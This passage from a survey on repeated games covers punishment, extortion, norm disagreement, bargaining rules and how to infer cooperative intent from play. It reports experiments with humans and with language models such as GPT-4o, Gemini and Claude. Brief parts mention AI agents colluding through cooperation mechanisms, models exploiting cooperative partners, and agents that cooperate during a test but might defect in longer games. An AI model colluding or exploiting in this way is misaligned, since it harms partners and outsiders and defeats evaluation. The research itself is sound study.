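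In the original experiment, people punished 1.66 times for every reward. All the models rewarded more than they punished. The last column below is the 40 tokens that players would get if nobody contributed or punished, plus the gain from each model's contributions.

| Players | Average contribution | Punishments per reward | Average earnings | Earnings without any punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
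| People | 18.3 | 1.66 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0.06 | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0.50 | 41.4 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 | 48.1 | 48.2 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 0.88 | 37.0 | 47.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 | 39.8 | 43.2 |

GPT-4o earned the most because it hardly ever punished, even though people and several other models contributed more. At its high reasoning setting, o3-mini earned less than it would have if nobody had done anything, though this figure comes from a single run. Groups can therefore reach a fairly efficient outcome with almost no fines. Rewards may still have worked as a deterrent if the models withheld them from low contributors, but we cannot tell from the overall ratio whether they did.

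The models' willingness to punish varied widely between tests. Li and Shirado ran one-round games in which a player could pay to punish someone who had acted uncooperatively. GPT-4o punished in 13 of 100 trials as the victim and in 98 as an onlooker, while o1 punished in 4 as the victim and 59 as an onlooker. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash punished every time in both roles, and its reasoning version punished in 74 trials as the victim and 81 as an onlooker. GPT-4o's frequent punishment as an onlooker is hard to reconcile with its record in the repeated game, so one-round tests may not predict well how a model will act when it meets the same players repeatedly.

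Fines also work only if players respond to them. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, gave six sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5 a game with the same payoffs for contributing as Fehr and Gächter's. The option to punish raises people's final contributions by about 12 tokens, but it lowered the models' by 0.25 to 2.32. Some models punished high contributors more than low ones, even in the first round. The largest model mostly punished low contributors, but cooperation did not increase. Teo warns that the targeting pattern was unstable and that the software counted unreadable answers as decisions not to punish.

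### Risks of a readiness to punish

A designer might have good reasons not to make an agent willing to punish. Mistakes can lead the agent to punish innocent partners or set off long cycles of retaliation, though forgiving strategies reduce this problem. Fines can also provoke counter-fines, as in the experiment by Bone and colleagues. An agent that only pauses its cooperation gives its partner less to retaliate against, especially if the partner knows when the pause will end.

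Another safeguard is to give up punishments that don't work. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, trained agents to recognize which actions of others hurt them, to impose larger fines for worse offenses, and to punish less often if defections did not decline. In a game where two agents collect coins and can harm each other by taking the wrong ones, their combined reward was 24.6, compared with 0.01 for agents without the ability to recognize harmful actions.

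Removing the rule for giving up hardly changed the reward, but the reward didn't include the cost of fines, which the rule is meant to reduce. A partner who understands the rule could also exploit it by ignoring the fines until they stop. An agent that punishes by withdrawing its cooperation doesn't face the same pressure to give in, at least in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting against a defector doesn't lower its payoff in that round.

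Extortion is a more serious concern, because the same conditional responses can enforce an unfair demand. Suppose an extortioner adjusts its play so that it always gains three times as much as its partner. In the running example, the partner does best by always cooperating, even though the extortioner then defects in 40% of rounds. The partner averages 0.8 per round and the extortioner 2.4. A selfish partner accepts this because permanent mutual defection would give it nothing.

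In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched people with either an extortionate or a generous opponent. The extortioners earned more than each person they played against, but less than the generous players. People refused to cooperate fully with the extortioners, which reduced their own gains and reduced the extortioners' gains even more. Under the three-to-one rule above, the extortioner loses three points for every point the partner gives up.

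Being willing to withdraw cooperation can protect an agent from extortion as well as help it extort others. An agent that never withdrew cooperation would be the easiest to extort. Whether a threat is defensive or extortionate depends on the agreement it supports, so a designer would have to specify which demands the agent may enforce. Even an agreement that is fair to its members may harm outsiders, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that mechanisms for cooperation could also help agents collude.

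Willingness to punish does not make an agent cooperative. According to *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, people who contribute only when threatened with punishment punish low contributors about as much as conditional cooperators do. A designer who wants an agent to cooperate has to build in cooperation separately.

### The willingness that the argument supports

When all four premises hold, the agent must be willing to make its later cooperation depend on what its partner has done, and the partner must have good reason to expect this. The partner's expected loss must be at least as large as its gain from deviating, with some margin if the partner has doubts. The agent doesn't have to want its partner to suffer, and it can resume cooperation as soon as the partner has lost enough.

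In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, the agent needs only a modest willingness to punish. It must be able to stop cooperating for a while, or to insist on penance, which leaves the agent better off. It does not need to impose fines that lower its own payoff or to punish a defection forever.

Being willing to take a loss in order to harm someone is necessary only when milder responses would not deter them. In Destroy the World, Bob's only effective threat lowers his own payoff by 10 in the round when he carries it out. In a large group, withdrawing cooperation may hurt too many innocent people, and the members may have no way to exclude or fine a free rider without losing much themselves. Any one member could then leave the punishing to others, but if every member did, nobody would be deterred.

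If a contract or a mediator enforces the agreement, the agent only has to accept terms that penalize defection, including its own. An agent that refused such terms could still cooperate with partners who care about it or have nothing to gain by deviating. With anyone else, it would have to rely on others being willing to punish.

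## Disagreement over which efficient outcome to play

An agent that wants efficient outcomes and is willing to punish still has to decide which outcome to enforce. In the running example, the efficient outcomes that patient players can sustain range from equal cooperation to arrangements that leave one player with almost nothing.

### An unequal agreement held in place by grim trigger

Suppose Ann defects in every second round while Bob always cooperates. Ann's payoff alternates between 2 and 3, and Bob's between 2 and −1, so Ann averages about 2.5 and Bob about 0.5. This outcome is efficient but very unequal. If either departs from the schedule, both defect forever.

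Bob must be willing to cooperate in both kinds of round. When it is Ann's turn to defect, he can expect −1, 2, −1, 2 and so on, which averages (2δ − 1)/(1 + δ). Defecting would give him 0, so he cooperates if δ ≥ 1/2. When both should cooperate, he can expect 2, −1, 2, −1 and so on, which averages (2 − δ)/(1 + δ). He could instead take 3 now and 0 afterwards, an average of 3(1 − δ). He cooperates when

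3δ² − δ − 1 ≥ 0, that is, when δ ≥ (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.77.

He has more reason to deviate in the rounds when Ann treats him well, because he knows that she will exploit him in the next one. Ann needs a δ of only about 0.26 to keep to the arrangement.

The unequal agreement takes more patience than equal cooperation, which requires a δ of at least 1/3, but both rely on the same threat. The threat deters Bob from exploiting Ann in either case, and under the unequal agreement it also gives him a reason to let her exploit him.

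### Two plans that collide

Suppose Ann follows this unequal plan while Bob follows the plan of equal cooperation, and both use grim trigger. Each plan is an equilibrium when both players follow it and δ is at least 0.77.

| Round | Ann | Bob | Payoffs (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 2, 2 |
| 2 | Defects, as her plan requires | Cooperates | 3, −1 |
| 3 | Cooperates, as her plan requires | Defects to punish her | −1, 3 |
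| 4 and later | Defects to punish him | Defects to punish her | 0, 0 |

Ann and Bob each follow a different efficient equilibrium exactly, and each sees the other deviate from it. At δ = 0.9, Ann averages 0.39 and Bob 0.35. Both would have done better if they had followed the same plan. Bob's would have given them 2 each, and Ann's would have given her 2.47 and him 0.58.

Milder punishments don't solve the problem. Suppose both players demand one round of penance instead, and Ann's plan then starts again with a round of mutual cooperation. Bob defects in round 3 to collect his penance, and Ann cooperates because her plan happens to require it. Bob thinks she has made amends, but Ann thinks he has cheated, so she collects penance from him in round 4. He sees this as a new offense and collects again in round 5. They end up taking turns exploiting each other, for an average payoff of about 1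 each, and each believes the other keeps offending and then making amends.

### Norms and normative disagreement

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gave an early account of this problem for AI systems that different developers train separately. It defines a norm as a prescribed behavior, a test for whether someone has deviated, and a punishment for deviating. Every equilibrium of a repeated game corresponds to a norm in this sense, so Ann and Bob were following different norms.

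One way to choose among norms is to rank outcomes by an impartial rule, one that would give the same ranking if the players swapped places. In the prisoner's dilemma, equal cooperation ranks first under all the usual impartial rules, so Ann could not use any of them to defend her plan. Equal cooperation gives the largest total payoff, the highest payoff to the worse-off player and the largest product of payoffs.

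In other games, the impartial rules lead to different outcomes. In an example from Stastny and colleagues, two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert, and get nothing if they go to different ones.

| | Bob chooses Bach | Bob chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Always choosing Bach gives the largest total payoff, which a utilitarian rule maximizes. Always choosing Stravinsky is best for the worse-off player, as an egalitarian rule requires. Tossing a fair coin that both can see gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, which maximizes the product of their average payoffs. Once they settle on a concert, neither gains by going to the other one, so neither needs to deter the other from cheating. But if Ann insists on Bach and Bob on Stravinsky, both get 0 in every round.

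To test how learning agents deal with such conflicts, Stastny and colleagues adapted an algorithm by Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich. Each agent learns to cooperate in the way that scores highest under a given rule, and punishes a partner who deviates from it. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained separately usually cooperated when they met. In games where impartial rules conflict, they did slightly worse if they had the same rule and much worse if they had different ones.

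One of these games is played on a grid with two kinds of coins. The agents can collect the first kind only together, and one agent benefits more from it. An agent can collect the second kind alone if the coin is its color. Under a rule that maximizes the total payoff, the agents always collect the joint coins, but under a rule that also gives weight to equality, the disadvantaged agent sometimes collects a coin of its own. The scores below run from 0, for a complete failure to cooperate, to 1, for the best outcome under either rule.

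| First agent accepts | Second agent accepts total only | Second agent accepts equality only | Second agent accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Some agents mistook a partner's efforts to follow the other rule for defection and punished them. The worst pairing scored 0.12. With the rules reversed, it scored 0.92, presumably because each agent then had the rule that favored its partner, so they had no reason for conflict.

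### Accepting several rules

The last row and column of the table show the remedy that Stastny and colleagues propose. An agent accepts a set of rules instead of a single one. If its partner seems to be following a different rule, the agent picks again at random from its own set. It punishes only behavior that looks like real defection. In the worst pairing, letting the first agent accept either rule raised the score from 0.12 to 0.91. In the repeated concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no rule in common.

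However, a stubborn partner can exploit this flexibility, because an agent that accepts either rule will end up following whichever one its partner insists on. Suppose that Ann's and Bob's developers each decide whether their agent will accept both concerts or only its favorite. If the agents are patient enough that the first few rounds don't matter, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Bob's agent accepts either | Bob's agent accepts only Stravinsky |
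|---|---|---|
| Ann's agent accepts either | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Ann's agent accepts only Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each developer prefers a stubborn agent if the other developer's agent is flexible, and a flexible one if the other's is stubborn. The developers are therefore playing a game of Chicken, and they face the same kind of disagreement as their agents.

The trade-off doesn't depend on this design. If Bob plays his part in an equilibrium, Ann does best by playing her part in the same one. If she plays her part in a different equilibrium, she can get no more than his would have given her, which is 2 if he insists on Stravinsky. Likewise, Bob can get at most 1 if she insists on Bach. An agent that does better than this against many kinds of partner must be willing to adapt, and others can take advantage of that.

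*Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) reports a simulation of a similar coordination game. When two agents that made the best reply to each other were paired, each kept playing its own favorite option and both earned nothing. Keeping to a favorite option worked better against agents that learned from experience, because the learners came to accept it.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, look for ways to limit the losses when neither side gives way. If two programs that read each other's code would otherwise reach a bad outcome, they can renegotiate to one that is better for both. Under fairly mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player can secure at least the payoff from the efficient outcome they like least. In the concert game, this is 2 for Ann and 1 for Bob, instead of 0 each. The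 result doesn't settle who gets more than this minimum.

### Focal points and symmetry

People often coordinate without talking by choosing an option that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. When two strangers can win a prize by naming the same number between 1 and 100, many people choose 1, 50 or 100. Symmetry can also suggest an answer. If the concerts were worth 3 and 2 to one player and 2 and 3 to the other, choosing between them by a public coin toss would be fair and efficient. So would taking turns, which *The Coordination Gap* (2026) identifies as the efficient and equal outcome in a similar repeated game. The players would still need a coin that both can see, or a shared idea of who goes first.

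Small differences in payoffs can make it harder for players to coordinate on a focal point. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) reports experiments in which people often coordinated on a prominently labelled option when both players' payoffs were equal. Coordination failed much more often when each option gave one player even slightly more than the other.

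Focal points also require players to notice the same things. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* that if Ann and Bob find different equilibria most prominent, there may be no unique focal point. They gave more than 20 language models questions from two earlier experiments, in which people tried to choose the same answer as a stranger. The models did about as well as people on one set of questions but clearly worse on the other, where they tended to pick whatever was in the middle. Asking them for the answer most culturally relevant to humans closed the gap.

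More reasoning did not help. One model wrote increasingly elaborate arguments and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list.

In repeated play, people often take turns getting their preferred option. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 instead chose its own favorite in every round of a game like the concert game. Its coordination improved when they prompted it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

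An even split is another common focal point, but it may waste value when the players need different things. In the negotiations in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), two language models asked for identical amounts of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds. In almost half of these rounds, another division would have been better for them jointly.

### Bargaining solutions

Bargaining theory has formal rules for choosing an efficient outcome, and the three applied to the concert game are among the best known. John Nash proposed the rule that maximizes the product of the players' gains over the disagreement point, which is what they get if they fail to agree.

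Some of these rules depend on the units used to measure payoffs. Doubling all of Bob's payoffs doesn't change what he wants, but it makes the game symmetric, with payoffs of 4 and 2 at one concert and 2 and 4 at the other. The concerts then tie under the utilitarian rule, and the egalitarian outcome changes from always Stravinsky to a coin toss. Nash's rule gives a coin toss in both cases. But *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) notes that even Nash's solution can change if we rescale payoffs in a way that keeps each player's ranking of outcomes but not the relative sizes of the gaps between them. A mediator who uses Nash's solution must therefore know the players' actual utilities, which they may have reason to misreport.

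The choice of disagreement point matters too. If both players get 0 when they fail to agree, the egalitarian rule selects Stravinsky every time. But Ann can guarantee herself 4/3 on average by choosing at random with the right probabilities, and Bob can guarantee himself 2/3. If gains are measured from these amounts instead, the rule selects Bach in two rounds out of nine, for average payoffs of 2.44 and 1.78. Two egalitarian agents could therefore still aim for different outcomes because they assume different disagreement points. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) observes that designers of learning agents usually leave the disagreement point implicit.

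There is no neutral way to decide which rule for choosing an efficient outcome is best. Stastny and colleagues compare four rules on five properties that theorists consider desirable, and each rule lacks at least one. For example, under Nash's rule, one player can end up worse off when the available payoffs improve.

### Talking before play

If Ann and Bob can talk first, they can agree on a concert, and neither will then want to break the agreement. But reaching an agreement is difficult, because each has an incentive to claim that they will accept only their favorite.

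In the experiments in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), communication between language models consistently improved coordination in the prisoner's dilemma, where the cooperative outcome is obvious, but not in a game like the concert game. One model, Llama 4 Maverick, coordinated slightly better over the rounds when it could not communicate, and slightly worse when it could.

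A shared goal of fairness can make agreement much more likely. In *Sharing the Road* (2026), language models bargained over road space on behalf of automated and human-driven vehicles. When both sides had fairness as a goal, they agreed 99% of the time. When only one side did, they agreed in 47% to 88% of cases, depending on the mix of traffic and which side had the goal. But even when both sides had it, only 73% of the outcomes met the study's standard of efficiency, because some agreements left road space unused.

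In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) studied bargaining between players of unequal strength. Two copies of a language model each try to cross a board, and must hand over a chip of the right color for each square. Reaching the goal is worth 20 points, and each remaining chip is worth 5. On some boards, one player can finish alone while the other needs at least one of the first player's chips. The stronger player may lose only 5 points by giving up a chip, while the weaker player scores nothing without it. Both can therefore gain from a deal, but the game doesn't determine how they should divide the gain.

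The models did poorly on these unequal boards, although each was playing against a copy of itself. They did better when they negotiated contracts in advance than when they relied on ordinary trading. In one version, a player could promise to hand over up to 20 points after reaching the goal, so the weaker player could offer points in return for help. Such contracts solve the problem of trust, but the players still have to agree on how many points to hand over.

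### Algorithms that compute a fair equilibrium

Developers could also let an algorithm choose. Littman and Stone (2005), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, turned the folk theorem into a fast method for finding an equilibrium of any two-player repeated game. Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, extended the approach to games in which each round consists of many moves. They look for the egalitarian point, the efficient outcome that makes the smaller of the two players' gains over their minmax payoffs as large as possible. The algorithm has four steps:

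1. It computes each player's minmax payoff and the strategy that the other would use to enforce it.
2. It finds the best possible outcome for each player. If one of these is already the egalitarian point, it goes straight to the last step.
3. Otherwise, it searches between the two outcomes. It chooses weights for the players' payoffs that make the two outcomes equally good, finds the best outcome under those weights, and replaces one of the original two with it. Each repetition cuts the area left to search by at least half.
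4. It has the players alternate between the final outcomes in whatever proportion equalizes their gains, and adds the threats from the first step.

In a grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, the new algorithm gave the players 88.8 each, compared with 46.5 under an earlier algorithm. In a game where one player started from a worse position, the earlier algorithm gave the players 32.1 and 42.1, and the new one gave them 37.2 each.

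These methods assume that players care only about their long-run average payoff. *Repeated games for multiagent systems* (Burkov and Chaib-draa, 2013) notes that artificial agents are usually neither extremely patient nor extremely impatient. With discounting, a schedule that alternates between good and bad rounds may fail even if its average payoff is attractive, as Ann's plan does when δ is below 0.77.

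Equilibria can also be hard to find when there are more than two players. In *The Myth of the Folk Theorem*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) proved that finding even an approximate equilibrium of a three-player repeated game is as hard as finding one in a two-player game played once, a problem that computer scientists believe has no fast general solution. Even estimating how severely two players can punish the third can be impractically slow. In *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) replied that the problem becomes manageable if the players have limited computing power, can remember information between rounds and can use public-key encryption.

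An algorithm can settle the disagreement only if both sides adopt it. *Efficient learning equilibrium* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2004) describes learning algorithms that aim for the largest total payoff. In the concert game, an agent with this goal would choose Bach in every round, while one aiming for Munoz de Cote and Littman's egalitarian point would choose it in only two rounds out of nine. If these two agents played each other and kept to their plans, they would go to different concerts in the other seven rounds.

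## What observed play can show about cooperative intent

When Ann followed an unequal plan and Bob an equal one, both ended up defecting forever, although each was willing to keep an efficient agreement. Someone who saw only their actions might have concluded that neither wanted to cooperate. Cooperative intent is the disposition to bring about and maintain mutually beneficial play, and a record of actions is limited evidence of it. Steady cooperation is consistent with strategies that respond to defection in completely different ways. And if the players are patient enough, any short record, even one of constant exploitation, is consistent with some equilibrium between selfish players.

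### Cooperation that hides the response to defection

Always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger prescribe the same action until somebody defects, so a longer record of mutual cooperation does not help to separate them. An observer who starts out thinking Bob is equally likely to use each of the three should still think so after a thousand rounds of mutual cooperation, because each strategy would have produced the same record. The observer can rule out always-defect after one round, but cannot tell whether Bob would tolerate a defection, retaliate once or never cooperate again.

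In the experiment reported in *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, participants tried to identify the strategies behind records of play in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When a record fitted several strategies equally well, they tended to infer one that punishes.

Cooperative strategies are hardest to tell apart when cooperation is most successful, because only rounds that follow a defection in the same game can separate them. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Without communication, people cooperated 49% of the time, and 46.5% of rounds followed a defection. When people could chat with the AI before each game, they cooperated 84% of the time, and only 15.8% of rounds followed a defection.

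### Any short record fits an equilibrium

Most folk theorems describe average payoffs over an endless game, which nobody ever observes. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, asked instead which actions an observer might see. He proved that in an infinitely repeated game with sufficiently patient players, any sequence of actions over any finite number of rounds can be the beginning of a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The theorem needs one of two conditions:

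- The game meets a condition much like Fudenberg and Maskin's full dimensionality.
- The repeated game has an equilibrium with constant actions that each player prefers to some other equilibrium with constant actions.

The prisoner's dilemma meets both conditions. A game in which all players always get the same payoff fails the first but can meet the second if the players could coordinate on either a good option or a bad one.

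The proof is short. Take any record of *T* rounds, and choose two equilibria of the repeated game, one of which is better for every player. The players then follow these rules:

1. For the first *T* rounds, they take the actions in the record.
2. If nobody has deviated by then, they play the better equilibrium from the next round on.
3. If anybody deviates, they switch at once to the worse equilibrium.

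Nobody gains by deviating from the second or third rule, because each prescribes an equilibrium. A player who deviates during the first *T* rounds can gain only for a limited time, and then loses the difference between the two equilibria in every later round. A patient player cares more about that loss.

In the running example, mutual grim trigger can serve as the better equilibrium and constant defection as the worse one. The hardest record to support is one in which a player cooperates for *T* rounds while the other defects. This player averages

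−(1 − δ^*T*) + 2δ^*T* = 3δ^*T* − 1

by going along with it, and 0 by refusing. Going along is worthwhile if δ^*T* ≥ 1/3, and the same condition is enough for every other record of that length.

| Length of the record | δ at which this construction supports every possible record |
|---|---|
| 5 rounds | 0.80 |
| 10 rounds | 0.90 |
| 20 rounds | 0.95 |
| 100 rounds | 0.99 |

At δ = 0.9, each of the 1,048,576 possible ten-round records is the beginning of some equilibrium path. In one of them, Ann cooperates ten times while Bob defects ten times. Ann's strategy may be to always cooperate and Bob's to always defect, or both may be following an equilibrium in which mutual cooperation begins in round 11.

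The theorem does not make these explanations equally likely. If agreements to start cooperating in round 11 are rare, ten defections in a row are strong evidence that Bob is simply a defector. But that conclusion depends on knowing which strategies are common or seeing Bob in other situations, because the ten rounds alone cannot show that he is unwilling to cooperate later. Nor would ten rounds of cooperation show that he would cooperate if he had nothing to gain from it.

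The theorem also does not imply that every strategy can be part of an equilibrium. Rasmusen points out that tit-for-tat is not subgame-perfect in his version of the prisoner's dilemma, although two tit-for-tat players cooperate constantly, and constant cooperation is an equilibrium outcome. The theorem fails when players are impatient or know which round is the last. In the running example, selfish players never cooperate in equilibrium if δ is below 1/3, so cooperation there must have some other explanation, such as a mistake.

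### Simple criteria and the agents they misjudge

Each criterion in the table rates some agents too high and others too low, so none of them accurately measures intent on its own.

| Criterion | Rated too highly | Rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | An agent that exploits a trusting partner in one round out of ten | Tit-for-tat against a constant defector |
| Joint payoff | Always-defect with a partner who always cooperates | Tit-for-tat against a constant defector |
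| Being an equilibrium strategy | Always-defect | Tit-for-tat |
| Never defecting first | Grim trigger, which never forgives an accident | Contrite tit-for-tat after a mistaken defection |
| Retaliation rate | Always-defect | Generous tit-for-tat |
| Returning to cooperation after punishment | An agent that returns only to exploit its partner again | An agent whose partner has never stopped defecting |
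| Accepting penance | Always-cooperate, which accepts any treatment | An agent that follows another norm and has not broken it |

A player's cooperation rate and joint payoff depend heavily on the partner. In the running example, a constant defector and an unconditional cooperator together earn 2 per round, while a tit-for-tat player and a constant defector together earn 0 per round from the second round on. Ranking players by joint payoff would therefore put the constant defector above the tit-for-tat player, even though the tit-for-tat player would have cooperated with any willing partner.

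The equilibrium criterion is even less suitable for judging cooperative intent, because constant defection always meets it and mutual tit-for-tat almost never does. Rasmusen's theorem also implies that we can't tell from a finite record of play whether a player is following an equilibrium.

We can infer little about an agent's cooperative intent from its retaliation unless we also know how it treats a partner who cooperates. An agent that always defects responds to every defection by defecting, so its retaliation rate is 100%.

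Willingness to make peace can mislead too. Suppose Bob repeats a three-round cycle in which he exploits Ann, goes through a round of mutual defection and then cooperates. He returns to cooperation after every punishment, but he averages about 1.67 per round while Ann averages 0.33. Accepting penance is also ambiguous, because a selfish player accepts it whenever δ is at least 1/3 and the partner is certain to insist on it. Bob's acceptance shows that he would rather restore cooperation than hold out, which may be all Ann needs to know, but it doesn't show that he cares about her.

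### Opponents that defect on purpose

A researcher can create the informative histories with a scripted opponent, a program with a fixed rule for when to cooperate. The table gives the number of rounds out of ten in which each of five agents would cooperate with each of three such programs. The opportunist cooperates once, then defects until its partner defects, and plays tit-for-tat from then on.

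| Agent | Partner always cooperates | Partner defects only in round 3 | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Opportunist | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Always-defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single defection by the partner separates always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The opportunist looks more cooperative than grim trigger in the middle column, but its play against a partner who always cooperates exposes it. Testing with only defecting partners would not distinguish it from tit-for-tat.

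Some differences between strategies appear only after the agent has defected without provocation. Contrite tit-for-tat and ordinary tit-for-tat respond identically to an opponent's unprovoked defection. To tell them apart, the researcher must change one of the agent's cooperative moves into a defection, retaliate, and see whether the agent then cooperates or defects in return. In Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber's experiment, a computer sometimes reversed people's choices, which produced such histories by chance.

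Random opponents are of limited use because they can make a selfish agent appear to retaliate. Nothing the agent does changes how a random opponent plays, so a selfish agent that recognizes one should defect in every round, including those after the opponent defects. However well a researcher designs the opponents' scripts, an agent that cooperates throughout the test may still defect in a longer game.

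### Eliciting and estimating strategies

Researchers can learn what strategies people use in the repeated prisoner's dilemma either by asking them to specify a strategy or by inferring it from their actions (Romero and Rosokha, 2023). A complete strategy covers histories that never occur, so asking people can reveal a punishment that nobody has provoked.

The least flexible way to ask people for their strategies is to have them choose from a list, which may not include the strategy they would really use. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy choice in the infinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, had people design strategies that played in their place. Asking for strategies this way hardly changed how people played. The strategies they designed included tit-for-tat and grim trigger, but seldom Pavlov.

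For the second method, researchers often use a technique from Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. It assumes that each person follows one strategy from a short list and departs from it by mistake with some fixed probability. The researcher then finds the mistake rate and the share of people using each strategy that make the observed choices most likely.

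Suppose the mistake rate is 10%, and Bob's partner defects only in round 3 of a five-round game. Bob cooperates three times, defects in round 4 and cooperates in round 5. Tit-for-tat predicts all five actions, so the probability of this record under tit-for-tat is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. Always-cooperate and grim trigger each get one action wrong, so the probability under either is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or 0.066. The record is therefore nine times as probable under tit-for-tat as under either of the others. But if the partner had never defected and Bob had always cooperated, the probability would be 0.59 under all three strategies.

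Anwar and Georgalos applied this technique to their experiment, in which each game continued after every round with probability 0.8. The table shows the estimated share of people using each strategy.

| Strategy | AI partner, no chat | AI partner, chat before each game | AI partner, chat before every round | Human partner, chat before every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
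| Always-cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Pavlov | 5% | 12% | 21% | 8% |
| Punishing for two rounds | 0% | 8% | 21% | 5% |
| *Rounds that followed a defection* | 46.5% | 15.8% | 16.1% | 28.5% |

Communication clearly reduced constant defection, which is easy to see in a record of play. The differences among the cooperative strategies are less certain. With chat before every round, people seem to have reciprocated with other people but cooperated unconditionally with the AI. But fewer than one in six rounds against the AI could help distinguish reciprocity from unconditional cooperation, and the difference in unconditional cooperation was not quite statistically significant.

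The estimates for GPT-5.2 also varied. Without chat, it seemed to use tit-for-tat in 90% of cases. With chat before each game, the estimates were 47% for tit-for-tat and 43% for grim trigger. Anwar and Georgalos attribute this to the different histories it faced, not to a change in the model.

### Changing the chance of another round

Researchers can vary the probability that the game continues. A selfish player has no reason to cooperate if that probability is too low. If an agent cooperates only when the game is likely to continue, it is probably cooperating to gain later payoffs.

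People's behavior largely fits this pattern. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) combined data from many experiments and found that cooperation is more likely when an equilibrium can support it. In their earlier experiment, when no equilibrium could support cooperation, it fell to low levels as participants gained experience.

*Who Cooperates in Repeated Games* found that more generous people cooperated more when the repeated game had no cooperative equilibrium, but not when it had one. It measured generosity by how much money people gave to a stranger who could do nothing in return. The paper concludes that people cooperate in repeated games mainly to increase their own long-term payoffs. Cooperation therefore reveals more about generosity when selfish players would have no reason to cooperate.

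A player's response to the continuation probability also depends on what they expect their partner to do. According to *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, people who use different strategies have different beliefs about their partners, and most choose strategies that make sense given those beliefs. Someone who defects may be willing to cooperate but expect to be exploited.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied the chance of another round in tournaments between language models and ten classic strategies. After each of five phases, strategies that had scored well became more common. With the payoffs used, grim trigger can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 0.5. The table gives cooperation rates for the more advanced models.

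| Chance of another round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 0.75 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 0.25 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini's near-total switch to defection suggests that its cooperation in longer games was largely strategic. GPT-4o-mini's cooperation did not depend on a long future, but this does not prove that it was generous. It was told to maximize its own score and may have failed to account for the continuation probability, so its steady cooperation could have been poor play.

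These rates also depend on who the partners were. In the shortest games, GPT-4o-mini died out after two phases, while Gemini went on to play mostly against copies of itself and a strategy that opens by defecting. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once.

One study measured each model's overall cooperation rate and how often it cooperated after each of the four possible results of the previous round. The rate after a model has defected against a cooperator is especially useful, because an exploiter would defect again. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku often returned to cooperation after exploiting its partner, and also after its partner had exploited it. Gemini was more likely to keep exploiting a cooperative partner.

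### Cooperation and exploitation by language models

The largest of these studies, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The opponents included fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, grim trigger, always-cooperate and always-defect. In the prisoner's dilemma and most other games, the models were told they would play exactly ten rounds. The table shows how three models played in the cooperation games.

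| Model | Cooperation overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | In the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | Under 2.7% |

The overall rate only counts cooperative moves. It may also distort differences between models, because the nine frontier models faced only fixed strategies, while the other sixteen also played one another.

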